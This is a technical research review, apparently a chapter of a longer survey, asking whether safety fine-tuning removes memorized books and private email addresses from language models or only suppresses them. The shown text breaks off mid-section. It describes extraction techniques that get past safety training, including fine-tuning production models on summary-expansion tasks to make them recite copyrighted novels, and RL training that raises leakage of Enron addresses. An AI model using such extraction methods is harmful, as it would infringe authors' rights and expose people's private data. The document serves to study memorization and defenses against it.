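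## How much less does the same model recite after safety fine-tuning?

In the standard test, Llama 3.1 70B recites long stretches of famous books before safety fine-tuning and almost nothing from the same books afterwards. But the base model usually receives the opening of a passage as plain text, while the fine-tuned model receives it as a message in a conversation, and the conversation format alone greatly reduces recitation. The published comparisons therefore don't show how much of the drop comes from changes to the weights.

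### Nine books, before and after

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Memorization*. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B on nine books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright works. The books ranged in popularity from *The Time Machine*, with about 546,000 ratings on the review site Goodreads, to three with no ratings. Project Gutenberg added two of the nine after the models' training data ended in December 2023, so those two served as negative controls.

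1. The researchers cut the first 2,000 and last 5,000 tokens from each book, to remove contents pages and licences.
2. They gave the model 500 tokens and compared the next 30 tokens it generated with the original, using greedy decoding.
3. They moved 30 tokens forward and repeated this to the end of the book.

Their main score is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. If the output and the original each contain 24 distinct tokens and share 12, the score is 12/36, or 0.33. A perfect recitation scores 1. The score ignores word order, so unrelated English passages still score above zero because they share words like "the" and "and". The table gives the median score over a book's passages. Its last column shows the aligned model after the researchers trained it further on passages from other books.

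| Books | Base model | Aligned model | Aligned model after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 1.0 | Near noise | About 0.9 |
| *The Time Machine*, *Peter Pan*, Spinoza's *Ethics*, *The First Book of Adam and Eve* | Above 0.4 | Near noise | Clearly higher |
| *Rosin the Beau*, *Science and Medieval Thought* | Below 0.2 | Near noise | No improvement |
| Two books added after the cutoff | Below 0.2 | Near noise | No improvement |

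A median can overstate how much recitation fell. If the aligned model still recited three in ten passages from a book, that book's median would hardly rise.

Other comparisons also show less recitation after fine-tuning, but the size of the drop varies. *A + B* (2024) scored Llama 2 on quotations and poems by how many short word sequences its output shared with the originals, on a scale of 0 to 100. The 70B model's score fell from 60 in the base version to 44 in the chat version for quotations, and from 13.5 to 4.5 for poems. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that the much larger Llama 3.1 405B's recitation of copyrighted books fell to near baseline.

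Ma and colleagues did the further training on 500 or 1,000 passages from 43 other Gutenberg books. Each example gave the start of a passage as the user's message and its continuation as the assistant's answer. Recall of *Alice* returned almost to the base model's level, and recall of the other four books that the base model could partly recite also improved. The same training barely changed the base model's own recall, though 500 examples slightly impaired it.

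Scores rose only for books that the base model could already recite at least in part. If the training had simply made the model better at guessing old-fashioned prose, the other four books' scores should have risen too. The researchers later tested 32 books with the 1,000-example version. *The Communist Manifesto* scored 0.95 and *Romeo and Juliet* 0.76, and scores correlated with the number of Goodreads ratings (0.5). Among the five books added after the cutoff, popularity made no difference.

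Ma and colleagues also looked at where the further training had changed the aligned model. They had trained only an adapter, whose corrections changed about 14% of the original weights by more than 1%, and only 0.15% by more than 100%. The larger changes were mostly in the earliest of the model's 80 blocks. In those blocks, the share of weights that changed was about seven times as large in the attention layers, which let the model draw on earlier tokens, as in the other layers.

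This map shows only where one adapter made corrections. It doesn't locate the stored text or the changes that had made the model stop reciting. Because the measure is relative, it also exaggerates changes to weights that were already tiny. Ma and colleagues didn't map the differences between the base model and the aligned one in the same way.

### Four possible causes of the fall

Ma and colleagues gave the base model bare text but put the aligned model's prompts in a chat format, so the fall they measured combines the effects of new weights and a new format. They also note that Meta's training includes measures against reciting, which may have contributed. In a commercial product, filters can reduce recitation further. Each cause needs its own comparison:

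| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Changed weights | The base and aligned models, both given bare text |
| Chat format | One aligned model, with and without the format |
| Training aimed at not reciting | Two copies of a model in the same format, only one of which had that training |
| Filters | The same weights inside and outside the product |

Ma and colleagues ran the weights themselves, so filters can't explain their results. Outsiders can't make the last comparison for a commercial product. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that the safeguards on four products deployed in 2025 did not prevent long, nearly verbatim recitation of some books, although most of their experiments recovered far less.

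### The effect of the chat format

In a chat format, the software inserts a marker after the user's message to show where the assistant's answer begins. If the message is the first half of a passage, the model has to continue the passage after a marker that wasn't in the original document.

Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, measured how the chat format affects memorization in aligned versions of Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B. For 50,000 random passages of web text, they calculated the probability each model assigned to the next 32 tokens. Adding the chat format, without changing the weights, substantially lowered measured memorization in all three models at every prompt length.

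Extra text alone doesn't have this effect. When the researchers put an unrelated document before a 128-token prompt, without a chat format, the passages that counted as extractable overlapped with the original set by 91% to 95%. The boundary before the answer therefore seems to matter much more than the added text.

When prompted with 128 tokens of bare text, the aligned models gave between 1.2% and 1.3% of the continuations a probability above about one in nine million. That threshold is far looser than the 0.1% used for books, and Satvaty and colleagues had no control group of unseen text. Some of their examples are also predictable, such as a series of error messages whose line numbers count upward. The figure is only rough evidence that aligned models retain memorized web text, and without base-model results for comparison, we can't tell how much they lost.

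A chat model may recite little of the training text it has stored. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 behave like a base model, and it produced more training text than any other model they had studied. Before that, it had looked about 50 times more private than any earlier model. They took 1,000 of the longest strings it had produced and prompted it with their openings in the ordinary way. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, so an ordinary prefix test would have missed over 96% of the stored strings in this sample.

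A related OpenAI model, which continued text instead of conversing, completed 75% of the same strings. This supports the idea that the format matters, but doesn't isolate the format's effect, because the two models had different weights. OpenAI hadn't released the base model that both came from.

A prefix test may also use the wrong kind of prompt for an aligned model. *Alpaca against Vicuna* (2024) reports that prompts written as instructions uncovered 23.7% more memorization in instruction-tuned models than the prefix test did.

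### Recitation at each stage of training

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with two models made from it using Tulu 3, an openly published fine-tuning recipe. One had only the supervised stage, and the other also had preference optimization and reinforcement learning. They measured recitation in four ways:

- For web text, they supplied 64 tokens and checked the next 32.
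- For books, they supplied 200 tokens and checked the next 50.
- For creative writing, they asked for stories, poems and speeches, and measured what share of the 11-word sequences also appeared in a large public training corpus.
- For quotation, they asked for a poem or the opening of a book by title and author, using only works in the public domain.

Except in creative writing, an output counted as recited if it reproduced more than half of the original words in order, allowing gaps. All figures are percentages.

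| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After the full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 33.4 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Books | 16.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Creative writing | 17.3 | 15.0 | 8.7 |
| Quotation on request | 26.5 | 30.0 | 28.0 |

Nearly all of the drop in recitation for books came with supervised fine-tuning, while most of the drop for creative writing came later. Quotation on request didn't drop, though it should have if fine-tuning had erased well-known passages. But better instruction-following may have hidden some loss, since a base model may store a poem and still not respond properly when asked for it.

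In describing their setup, Chen and colleagues don't say whether they gave the fine-tuned models the web and book passages in a chat format. If they did, the first drop mixes the effects of the changed weights and the chat format, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment. The later drop is easier to attribute to the weights because it is between two fine-tuned models that presumably received the same prompts.

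### Training a model not to recite

Chen and colleagues also tested training meant to reduce recitation. They took the 16,000 web passages that a model recited most closely, had another model paraphrase each one, and used DPO to train the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced recitation of books from 15.6% to 1.6%, even though the training passages came from the web. Quotation on request fell from 26.5% to 1.5%. With random passages instead of memorized ones, recitation of books fell only to 12.6%, so most of the reduction came from training on memorized text.

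Another version of the training taught the Tulu model to favor copying only when a system message allowed it. This short message, which comes before the user's request, either permitted or forbade copying. With the same weights, the model recited 14.4% of the web passages when copying was permitted and 0.1% when it was forbidden. The passages it recited with permission must therefore still have been in the weights when copying was forbidden.

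The 0.1% figure makes the control over copying look more precise than it was, because forbidding copying also made the model much worse at following instructions. A milder version of the training, which mixed in ordinary preference data, produced a model that recited 16.1% with permission and 7.6% without it. An instruction not to copy had less effect on a model without this training, reducing its recitation of web text only from 19.9% to 16.0%. So training can make a model follow an instruction not to recite without erasing the text it could recite.

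Training can also target particular strings. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) invented 100 private identifiers and added them to ordinary preference data for two small Gemma models from Google. In each added pair, the better answer withheld an identifier and the worse one revealed it. Models trained with these pairs gave the identifiers lower probability than models trained on only the ordinary data.

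But those comparison models had never seen the identifiers, so the experiment didn't test whether training removes a memorized string. In the larger model (2 billion weights), the average log-probability per token fell from −7.3 to −31.9 with the most privacy data. When a string is far less probable than in a model that never saw it, that is a sign of suppression rather than erasure, and the unusually low probability is a trace of the training.

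The researchers also tested whether someone could identify which preference examples a model had trained on. This became harder overall, but when they used the most privacy data, it was no harder than before for the ordinary examples about helpfulness and harmlessness. They caution that their results don't show that the models resist extraction, and they didn't test text from pretraining.

### Scoring a passage without asking for it

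A more informative test would give the base and aligned models a memorized passage as bare text and compare the probabilities they assign to its tokens. Neither model would generate text, so the aligned one could not refuse or start a conversation.

Take the earlier example of a 50-token passage that a base model recites about three times in five, with a code length of 0.7 bits. Fine-tuning could stop the recitation in very different ways:

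| State of the aligned model | Code length | How often it recites the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first token has become improbable, at 1 in 10,000 | 14 bits | About once in 16,000 attempts |
| The passage is gone, and ordinary prediction needs 2.5 bits per token | 125 bits | Effectively never |

A test with a few hundred samples would probably find no recitation in either case. The code lengths differ by 111 bits because in the first case the model gives a low probability to the start of the passage but still predicts the rest well, while in the second it predicts the whole passage poorly. If the bare passage still took only 0.7 bits to encode, it would still be fully accessible in the weights, and the chat format or a filter would be the likely reason the model doesn't recite it.

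Several studies have made part of this comparison. Satvaty and colleagues scored bare passages in aligned models, but not in the corresponding base models. In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues scored passages in base models, but not in the corresponding aligned models. Chen and colleagues scored 10,000 web passages before and after their training against recitation, and found that the passages with the highest initial probabilities tended to lose the most probability. However, that training differs from ordinary safety fine-tuning, and a passage that a model already predicts almost perfectly can't become much more probable.

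Banaei and colleagues came closest to measuring how much less a model recites after ordinary safety fine-tuning. In their experiment, on average, most of the faint trace left by seeing a document once survived the full OLMo 2 recipe. The evidence about individual documents weakened somewhat more. A test that used the same bare-text scores to tell training documents from unseen ones kept 74% of its advantage over guessing.

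None of these studies took passages that a base model can recite and scored them, as bare text, in both that model and its ordinary aligned version. A good first test would use *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and Llama 3.1 70B, with books published after the model's training cutoff as controls. Meta has released the weights for both versions, and each passage would need only one run through each.

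## If recitation returns after further training, was the text there all along?

If a model stops reciting a long passage, then recites it again after training on unrelated material, nearly all of that passage must have stayed in the weights. Ma and colleagues' aligned Llama model recited *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* again after training on other books. Researchers have since reported similar recoveries of modern novels and private email addresses. The inference holds for long runs of text, but not for the short matches behind some of the best-known figures. Recovering part of a text also doesn't show what happened to the rest.

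### Where recited text can come from

A fine-tuned model's weights depend on the old weights and the tuning data. Its output depends on the new weights, the prompt and chance. An output can therefore hold no more information about a particular text than these sources supply together:

old weights + tuning data + prompt + log₂(number of attempts)

The last term accounts for lucky matches. Picking the output that best matches the original uses information from the original, at most 6.6 bits when there are 100 outputs to choose from.

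To conclude that the text came from the old weights, researchers have to rule out the other sources:

- The tuning data may contain the text, or long quotations from it, so that the model relearns it.
- The prompt may give away the wording.
- The match may be short enough for the model to hit on by chance.

Much of the answer depends on the length of the match. A 460-word passage is about 620 tokens. At the 2.5 bits per token assumed earlier, a model that writes well but has never seen the passage would need about 1,550 more bits of information to reproduce it. Neither luck nor a short description of the scene can supply that much. A five-word phrase needs only about 17 bits. Searching 30,000 outputs for the phrase can supply up to 15 of those, and a name or two in the prompt could supply the rest.

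### Tuning on one novelist, reciting another

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, first released in March 2026 and later revised, Xinyue Liu and colleagues tested three models on 81 copyrighted books: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public. All three had been through safety fine-tuning and refused direct requests for long excerpts.

The researchers fine-tuned each model to expand plot summaries into passages of prose. They then gave it summaries of passages from a book not in the tuning data, and collected 100 outputs for each summary. A typical passage was 300 to 500 words, and its summary was about half that length.

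For 30 of the books, the tuning data came from the same author's other works. For the remaining 51, by 32 different authors, it came only from Haruki Murakami's works, so the models very likely didn't learn the tested text from the tuning data.

The paper's main score is coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within a matching run of five or more words in any of the outputs. The calculation first discards five-word runs that also appear in the prompt. This measure is much looser than the one used for the earlier Llama coverage figures, which required 50-token continuations.

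Before tuning, GPT-4o's coverage averaged 7.4%, and no output matched more than 26 consecutive words. Across the three models, coverage averaged 35% after tuning on the same author and 49% after tuning on Murakami, and the longest matches reached about 460 words. The table shows GPT-4o's results for six books before and after tuning on Murakami.

| Book | Coverage before (%) | Coverage after (%) | Longest run before (words) | Longest run after (words) | Runs over 20 words after |
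|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9 | 91.9 | 11 | 394 | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8 | 79.2 | 15 | 467 | 485 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8 | 53.8 | 13 | 354 | 106 |
| *The Client* | 7.7 | 47.2 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Water Dancer* | 5.5 | 33.4 | 17 | 23 | 1 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3 | 25.4 | 13 | 15 | 0 |

The choice of Murakami made little difference. When the researchers used other randomly chosen authors for five of the tests, coverage stayed almost the same (correlation 0.98). Tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels also gave similar results for Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Woolf died in 1941, more than forty years before Atwood's novel came out, so the tuning data can't have contained it.

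### The trouble with five-word matches

In September 2026 Cooper published a critique of the coverage score in an earlier version of the paper. Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine extraction and that fine-tuning can reveal memorized text. Cooper had worked with colleagues who used fine-tuning to extract news articles from ChatGPT.

The main objection is that a five-word match is too short, since the usual minimum is about 37 words. A good writer will often produce a phrase like "two cups on the table" without having memorized it. The released code also counts generously. It treats a contraction such as "don't" as two words, and if a phrase occurs six times in a book, it counts a single match as covering all six places.

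Cooper also argues that the summaries may leak the wording. They keep the names, the events and the order of the original sentences, and the program removes a match only if the prompt contains five consecutive words from it. A model could therefore reassemble a phrase from scattered words, as in the earlier example of Frodo and Sam. The risk is greater for GPT-4o because the released code includes an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order.

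A negative control, using books published after the models were trained, could have measured both problems. Neither version of the paper includes one.

Tuning raised coverage of John Grisham's thriller *The Client* sixfold, to 47.2%, but the longest run of reproduced words grew only from 15 to 20. *Between the World and Me* had only slightly higher coverage, yet GPT-4o reproduced 354 consecutive words of it. Of 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper counted 24 with coverage between 20% and 51% and no run longer than 20 words. These run lengths come from comparing each output only with the passage it was meant to expand, so they could miss text from elsewhere in the book. Even so, coverage can clearly rise a long way without much recitation, perhaps because the tuned model has become better at turning a detailed summary into a novelist's prose.

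### Measuring the false positives

The revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* breaks the coverage down by match length, assigning each covered word to the longest matching run that contains it.

| Length of run | Tuned on the same author (% of covered words) | Tuned on another author (% of covered words) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 89.8 | 76.6 |
| 10 to 19 words | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| 20 to 49 words | 1.8 | 6.1 |
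| 50 words or more | 1.7 | 5.6 |

When the tuning data came from Murakami, coverage averaged 49% of the words in the books. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of that coverage, or roughly 3% of the words in the books. Most of the coverage therefore came from shorter runs, the kind Cooper objects to.

As with base models, some books are far above the average. Runs of over 50 words in GPT-4o's outputs covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. In Gemini's outputs, they covered 41.6% of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*. For these books, the case for memorization doesn't depend on the five-word score.

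The revised version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Coverage averaged 0.9% when the researchers compared 30 books with unrelated books, and 11.1% when they compared the same 30 with the tuned models' outputs for unrelated books. Stock phrases can therefore explain part of a typical score, but not most of it.

Neither comparison tests for leakage. In both, the matches came from outputs or books unrelated to the tested book, so no summary had supplied its characters or events. The chance level for a book tested with its own summaries could be much higher than 11.1%, and measuring it would require testing new books.

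Another check was whether passages with more revealing summaries produced longer matches, as they should if the summaries were giving away the text. On average, a summary contained 57% of the names in its passage and 20% of the passage's other meaningful words. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, four measures of this overlap had almost no correlation with the longest match (all within 0.09 of zero). Because the check used only the longest match for each passage, it is good evidence that the summaries don't explain the long runs, but very little evidence about the five-word runs.

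Stronger evidence comes from cases where a model recited the wrong passage. Of GPT-4o's verbatim runs over 20 words, 39.9% came in response to a summary of a different part of the book, compared with 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. A summary is very unlikely to reveal twenty consecutive words from a scene it doesn't describe. One passage near the end of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries from across the novel.

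The researchers take this as a sign that models store text by association, with similar passages close together. The wrong passage was 4.4 times as likely as a randomly chosen one to be among the tenth of the book most similar to the summary. This shows which prompts bring out a passage, but not how the weights store it.

### Why invented stories recovered less

The researchers also tuned the models on machine-written stories, to see whether training them to expand summaries was enough to bring text back. They tested the tuned models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The figures for the machine-written stories come from Cooper's account of the paper's results.

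| Model | Coverage after invented stories (%) | Longest run (words) | Coverage after Murakami (%) | Longest run (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4 | 18 | 72.3 | 425 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2 | 64 | 70.8 | 326 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.3 | 90 | 50.6 | 244 |

For GPT-4o, the invented stories tripled coverage, from 6.3% to 19.4%, but did not lengthen the longest run. This is another sign that something other than recitation can raise the five-word score. Cooper points out that the earlier version called this result "near-zero extraction", although in the main experiments the same score would count as almost a fifth of the book. The revised version calls the gain marginal, which is still hard to reconcile with a tripling.

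The researchers attribute the difference in the long runs to overlap with the pretraining data. The models had very probably seen Murakami and Woolf before, but not the invented stories. One plausible mechanism is that a model that has memorized parts of Murakami can lower its loss during tuning by reciting them, and so learns to recite whenever it recognizes a plot. With an invented story, the model would have no memorized text to recite.

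But Murakami's and Woolf's works are also literary prose, unlike the invented stories. Cooper suggests that tuning on such prose might make a model better at producing wording like that in books. This could raise the number of short matches, but it can't explain 425 consecutive words of Atwood. Researchers could test whether recitation requires tuning on familiar text or only on good prose by using novels published after the models were first trained.

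### Which claims about the books survive

The critique doesn't account for the long runs. They're far too long to be chance, the summaries didn't contain them, and the tuning data came from other authors. GPT-4o's weights must have held most of *Coraline* even when the aligned model was producing no more than 11 consecutive words of it.

The headline claim that models reproduce up to 85–90% of a book doesn't hold as stated. The figure doesn't distinguish five-word matches from 400-word ones, and it combines passages found in about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. Someone would need the book to write the summaries, find the matches and put them in order. Cooper estimates that GPT-4o's outputs alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 a book. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of what the weights contain than of what a reader could get from them.

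The paper also reports that the three models memorized the same parts of the same books. Their coverage scores for individual books correlate at 0.90 or more. But all three worked from the same summaries, so any wording from the books that leaked into those summaries would also make the models agree. The finding would be more convincing if it were based only on long runs of matching text.

The evidence that the models learned from complete pirated copies, and not from excerpts on the web, is weaker. The researchers searched two large web collections for the 50 longest runs from each book, and on average 61% were missing. When they ignored capitals and punctuation, the figure fell to 26%. Even 26% is too high, because it includes a passage from Veronica Roth's *Divergent* that was on a web page in one of the collections, where formatting broke up the match. Pirated copies are still a plausible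 source, since nearly all the books are in known pirate libraries.

### Private addresses that come back

Email addresses are too short to provide the kind of evidence that a 400-word run does, so experiments on them depend much more on controls.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, used the Enron emails, a large collection of workplace messages made public during an investigation of the company. They trained three aligned models to answer 1,052 factual questions, such as a little-known person's date of birth, and rewarded correct answers. This training data contained no email addresses. Before and after the training, they asked the models for the addresses of 200 Enron employees by name, and separately asked them to list any addresses they knew. The table shows how many real addresses each model gave.

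| Model | Of 200 named people, before | Of 200 named people, after | Listed freely, before | Listed freely, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

The training seems to have improved DeepSeek's ability to retrieve what it had already learned. The number of addresses it gave for named people more than doubled, while its refusal rate stayed at 8.8%, so fewer refusals can't explain the increase. It also wasn't simply making up more addresses, since about 82% of those it listed freely were real both before and after the training.

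The size of the effect is less certain. Zhang and Mireshghallah report each model at the point in training where it recalled the most addresses, which tends to make the increase look larger. They removed addresses that follow an obvious pattern, such as firstname.lastname, but a model could still guess some of the others. As a control, they used 100 invented employees, whose addresses the models never produced. But those addresses ended in arbitrary two-digit numbers, so they may have been harder to guess than the real ones.

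A better control would be a model that had never seen the addresses, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one in *Sleeping Secrets*. They also taught small models (at most 4 billion weights) 3,000 pairs of names and Enron addresses, then trained them on Wikipedia text until they gave fewer of 100 target addresses. They then fine-tuned each model on address-like answers it had generated itself.

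Self-generated data is useful for a recovery test because it can't contain any information about the targets that wasn't already in the model's weights, unless the researchers add it through their questions. In one version, Li and colleagues ruled that out by asking only about people who appeared nowhere in the data. None of the generated answers contained a target address, but GPT-2 Medium's recall of the targets still rose from 42% to 57%.

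As a control, Li and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 Medium the same way but without the 100 targets, and applied the same fine-tuning changes to both models.

| Model | Recall before (%) | Recall after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Had learned the target addresses | 42 | 63 |
| Had never seen them | 13 | 13 |

The second model got 13% right because the researchers had made each person's name from the address, so some addresses were guessable. The tuning didn't help it guess any more of them. The first model's gain therefore depended on something it had learned from the targets.

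One weakness is that Li and colleagues computed the changes for the first model and copied them to the second. The changes may have suited the second model's weights less well, which would also lower its score. Retraining each model separately would test this, though the two models would then have different tuning data.

Other results suggest that the recovered addresses weren't necessarily stored whole. When Li and colleagues replaced the addresses with random strings unrelated to the names, recovery was much weaker. A model may have kept only a faint trace of an address, and the tuning may have helped it fill in the rest from the usual patterns. The same tuning recovered almost nothing after deliberate unlearning. Li and colleagues caution that successful recovery doesn't show that individual memories stayed intact.

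### What a partial recovery leaves open

For GPT-4o and Gemini, outsiders can't test the base model, so nobody outside the companies can say how much recitation safety fine-tuning took away. Llama 3.1 405B allows that comparison, because Meta released the weights from before and after. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports these coverage scores:

| Stage | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0 |
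| After instruction tuning | 10.5 to 24.5 |
| After further tuning on Murakami | 49.7 to 80.3 |

Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the Murakami tuning was in English. After instruction tuning, the lowest score was close to the 11.1% that the other models reached with unrelated books, but the highest was more than twice that, so some recitation may have remained at that stage. Most of the lost coverage then returned. The lowest final score, 49.7%, calls for some caution because it falls within the range that Cooper found without any long runs, but the highest is well above that range.

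Suppose that a base model could recite a whole book, and that after safety fine-tuning and a recovery test it recites 70% of it. The recovered share is

r = s × e

where s is the share of the book still in the weights after safety fine-tuning, and e is the share of this surviving text that the test brings out. If safety fine-tuning erased nothing and the test was imperfect, s is 1 and e is 0.7. If it erased 30% and the test was perfect, s is 0.7 and e is 1. Many combinations in between give the same result. Because e can't be more than 1, s must be at least 0.7, but the test alone can't show whether the other 30% is gone.

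The recovery test might also overwrite some of the text it is meant to reveal, because further tuning changes the weights. The recovered share would then understate how much of the text had survived safety fine-tuning.

Researchers can estimate e by giving the base model the same further tuning and prompts. Safety fine-tuning can't have erased anything from the base model, so if that model also ends up at 70%, the test's imperfection is enough to explain the shortfall. If it stays near 100%, partial erasure becomes more likely, though the test might still work less well on the aligned model because safety fine-tuning may have created obstacles that the base model doesn't have.

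Ma and colleagues ran this control, and the base model's recall barely changed. The aligned model's recall of *Alice* returned almost to the base model's level, so erasure can account for little of its earlier loss of recall for that book. But they used plain passages as prompts, so their experiment can't show how well summaries work on Llama 3.1 405B.

Even a complete recovery doesn't prove that every detail survived. If safety fine-tuning had erased a few predictable words from a passage, the model could restore them from context, as a reader can fill in a smudged word. This matters most for short or regular text such as email addresses. In a 400-word passage, the model could guess many of the common words from its general skill with language, but not hundreds of an author's particular choices, so most of those must have stayed in the weights.

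A failure to recite is harder to interpret. GPT-4o was given summaries of passages from *The Client* and asked to write the passages, but it never produced more than 20 consecutive words of the originals. The model may never have memorized the book, it may have lost the text during safety fine-tuning, or the summaries may have been the wrong prompts. An outsider can't tell which without access to the base model.

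## What does preference training change inside the model?

Preference training changes how probable a model's answers are, usually through small changes to the weights. In theory, even if training heavily penalizes reciting a memorized passage, the passage stays far more probable than it would be in a model that never saw it. Most evidence from studies of models' internals fits this, but researchers have mainly studied toxic language, vocabulary and facts rather than memorized passages.

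### Reward minus penalty

RLHF tries to raise a model's average reward without moving the model far from where it started. For a prompt x and possible answers y, it looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the model's answers. π_ref is the starting model, usually produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has the same objective, with a different source of reward (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

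Making an answer more probable earns more of its reward, but each further increase costs more. At the optimum, moving probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its reward over β, then rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

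Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it doesn't need a separate model to score answers. The normalizing term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The difference in their rewards then depends only on their probabilities under the model being trained and the reference model.

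### What a penalty does to a recited passage

Suppose the starting model responds to a prompt by reciting a passage with probability 0.9. The reward is −5β for reciting it and zero for anything else. Since exp(−5) is about 0.0067:

- The recitation's share becomes 0.9 × 0.0067 = 0.0061.
- The share of all other answers stays at 0.1.
- The new probability of reciting is 0.0061 / (0.0061 + 0.1), or about 0.057.

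The model still recites the passage about once in 17 attempts. Larger penalties make recitation rarer, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

| Penalty | Probability of reciting | Code length of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| 2β | 0.55 | 0.9 bits |
| 5β | 0.057 | 4.1 bits |
| 10β | 0.0004 | 11 bits |
| 16β | 0.000001 | 20 bits |

Even with a penalty of 10β, the passage is still about 10³⁴ times as probable as 50 tokens of ordinary prediction, which take 125 bits by the earlier figure. Lowering its probability to that level would take a penalty of about 89β.

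### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes outputs, and many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. A model could match the formula exactly by making only the first token of the passage improbable and leaving the rest unchanged. The formula also describes the optimum, which real training only approximates. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards only for answers it generates, so training can't directly penalise a recitation that the model never produces during training.

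The formula also applies to each prompt separately. If no training prompt leads to a particular book, the formula doesn't predict a change in the model's response to that book, although training on other prompts may still affect it. Preference data consists mostly of conversations, so the training probably doesn't cover prompts that contain only the opening of a chapter.

The penalty also doesn't protect everything the base model stored. It keeps the model close to π_ref, so it won't bring back a passage if supervised fine-tuning has already erased it. Some newer reinforcement learning methods, such as DAPO, drop the penalty.

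### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after several kinds of preference training and reinforcement learning. Most of the weights did not change. Those that did were scattered through almost every layer, and when the researchers repeated the training but updated only those weights, they got nearly the same model.

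They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that this is unreliable because weights differ so much in size. A weight of 0.0005 could change by 2% and still count as unchanged. They applied a threshold relative to each weight's size to models trained with checkable answers and found that fewer weights had stayed the same.

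| Training | Unchanged weights, Mukherjee and colleagues | Unchanged weights, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6% to 15% | 0.6% to 18.8% |
| Preference training or reinforcement learning | 68.5% to 96% | 36% to 92% |

Rounding hides many of the changes. Models usually store their weights in the 16-bit format bf16, in which neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so a smaller change can vanish. In *AuroraRL* (2026), only 1.27% of the weights that changed in a single training step still looked different after rounding. Training programs often keep a more precise copy of the weights, so the small changes are not necessarily lost. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that changes can build up in this copy until they are large enough to show after rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised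 the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity (the share of weights that seem unchanged) disappeared.

Preference training changes few weights mainly when its examples resemble what the model already writes. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and another limit on the size of updates made almost no difference, with 68.8% of the weights staying the same without them and 69.8% with them.

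These counts are only weak evidence about stored text, because a passage may depend on many weights, and changing a tenth of them could ruin it or hardly affect it. Still, the counts fit Chen and colleagues' finding that nearly all of the drop in book recitation under the Tulu 3 recipe came with supervised fine-tuning. In the 8-billion-weight Tulu 3 model, the DPO stage that followed left 81.4% of the weights unchanged. Some DPO runs change the weights even less. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) excluded two DPO models from its averages because their weights barely differed from those of the models they were compared with.

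### Toxic language after DPO

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined how DPO affects a model's ability to produce insults. They used GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. Each neuron responds to a particular pattern in the model's activations by adding a fixed vector to them that makes certain words more probable.

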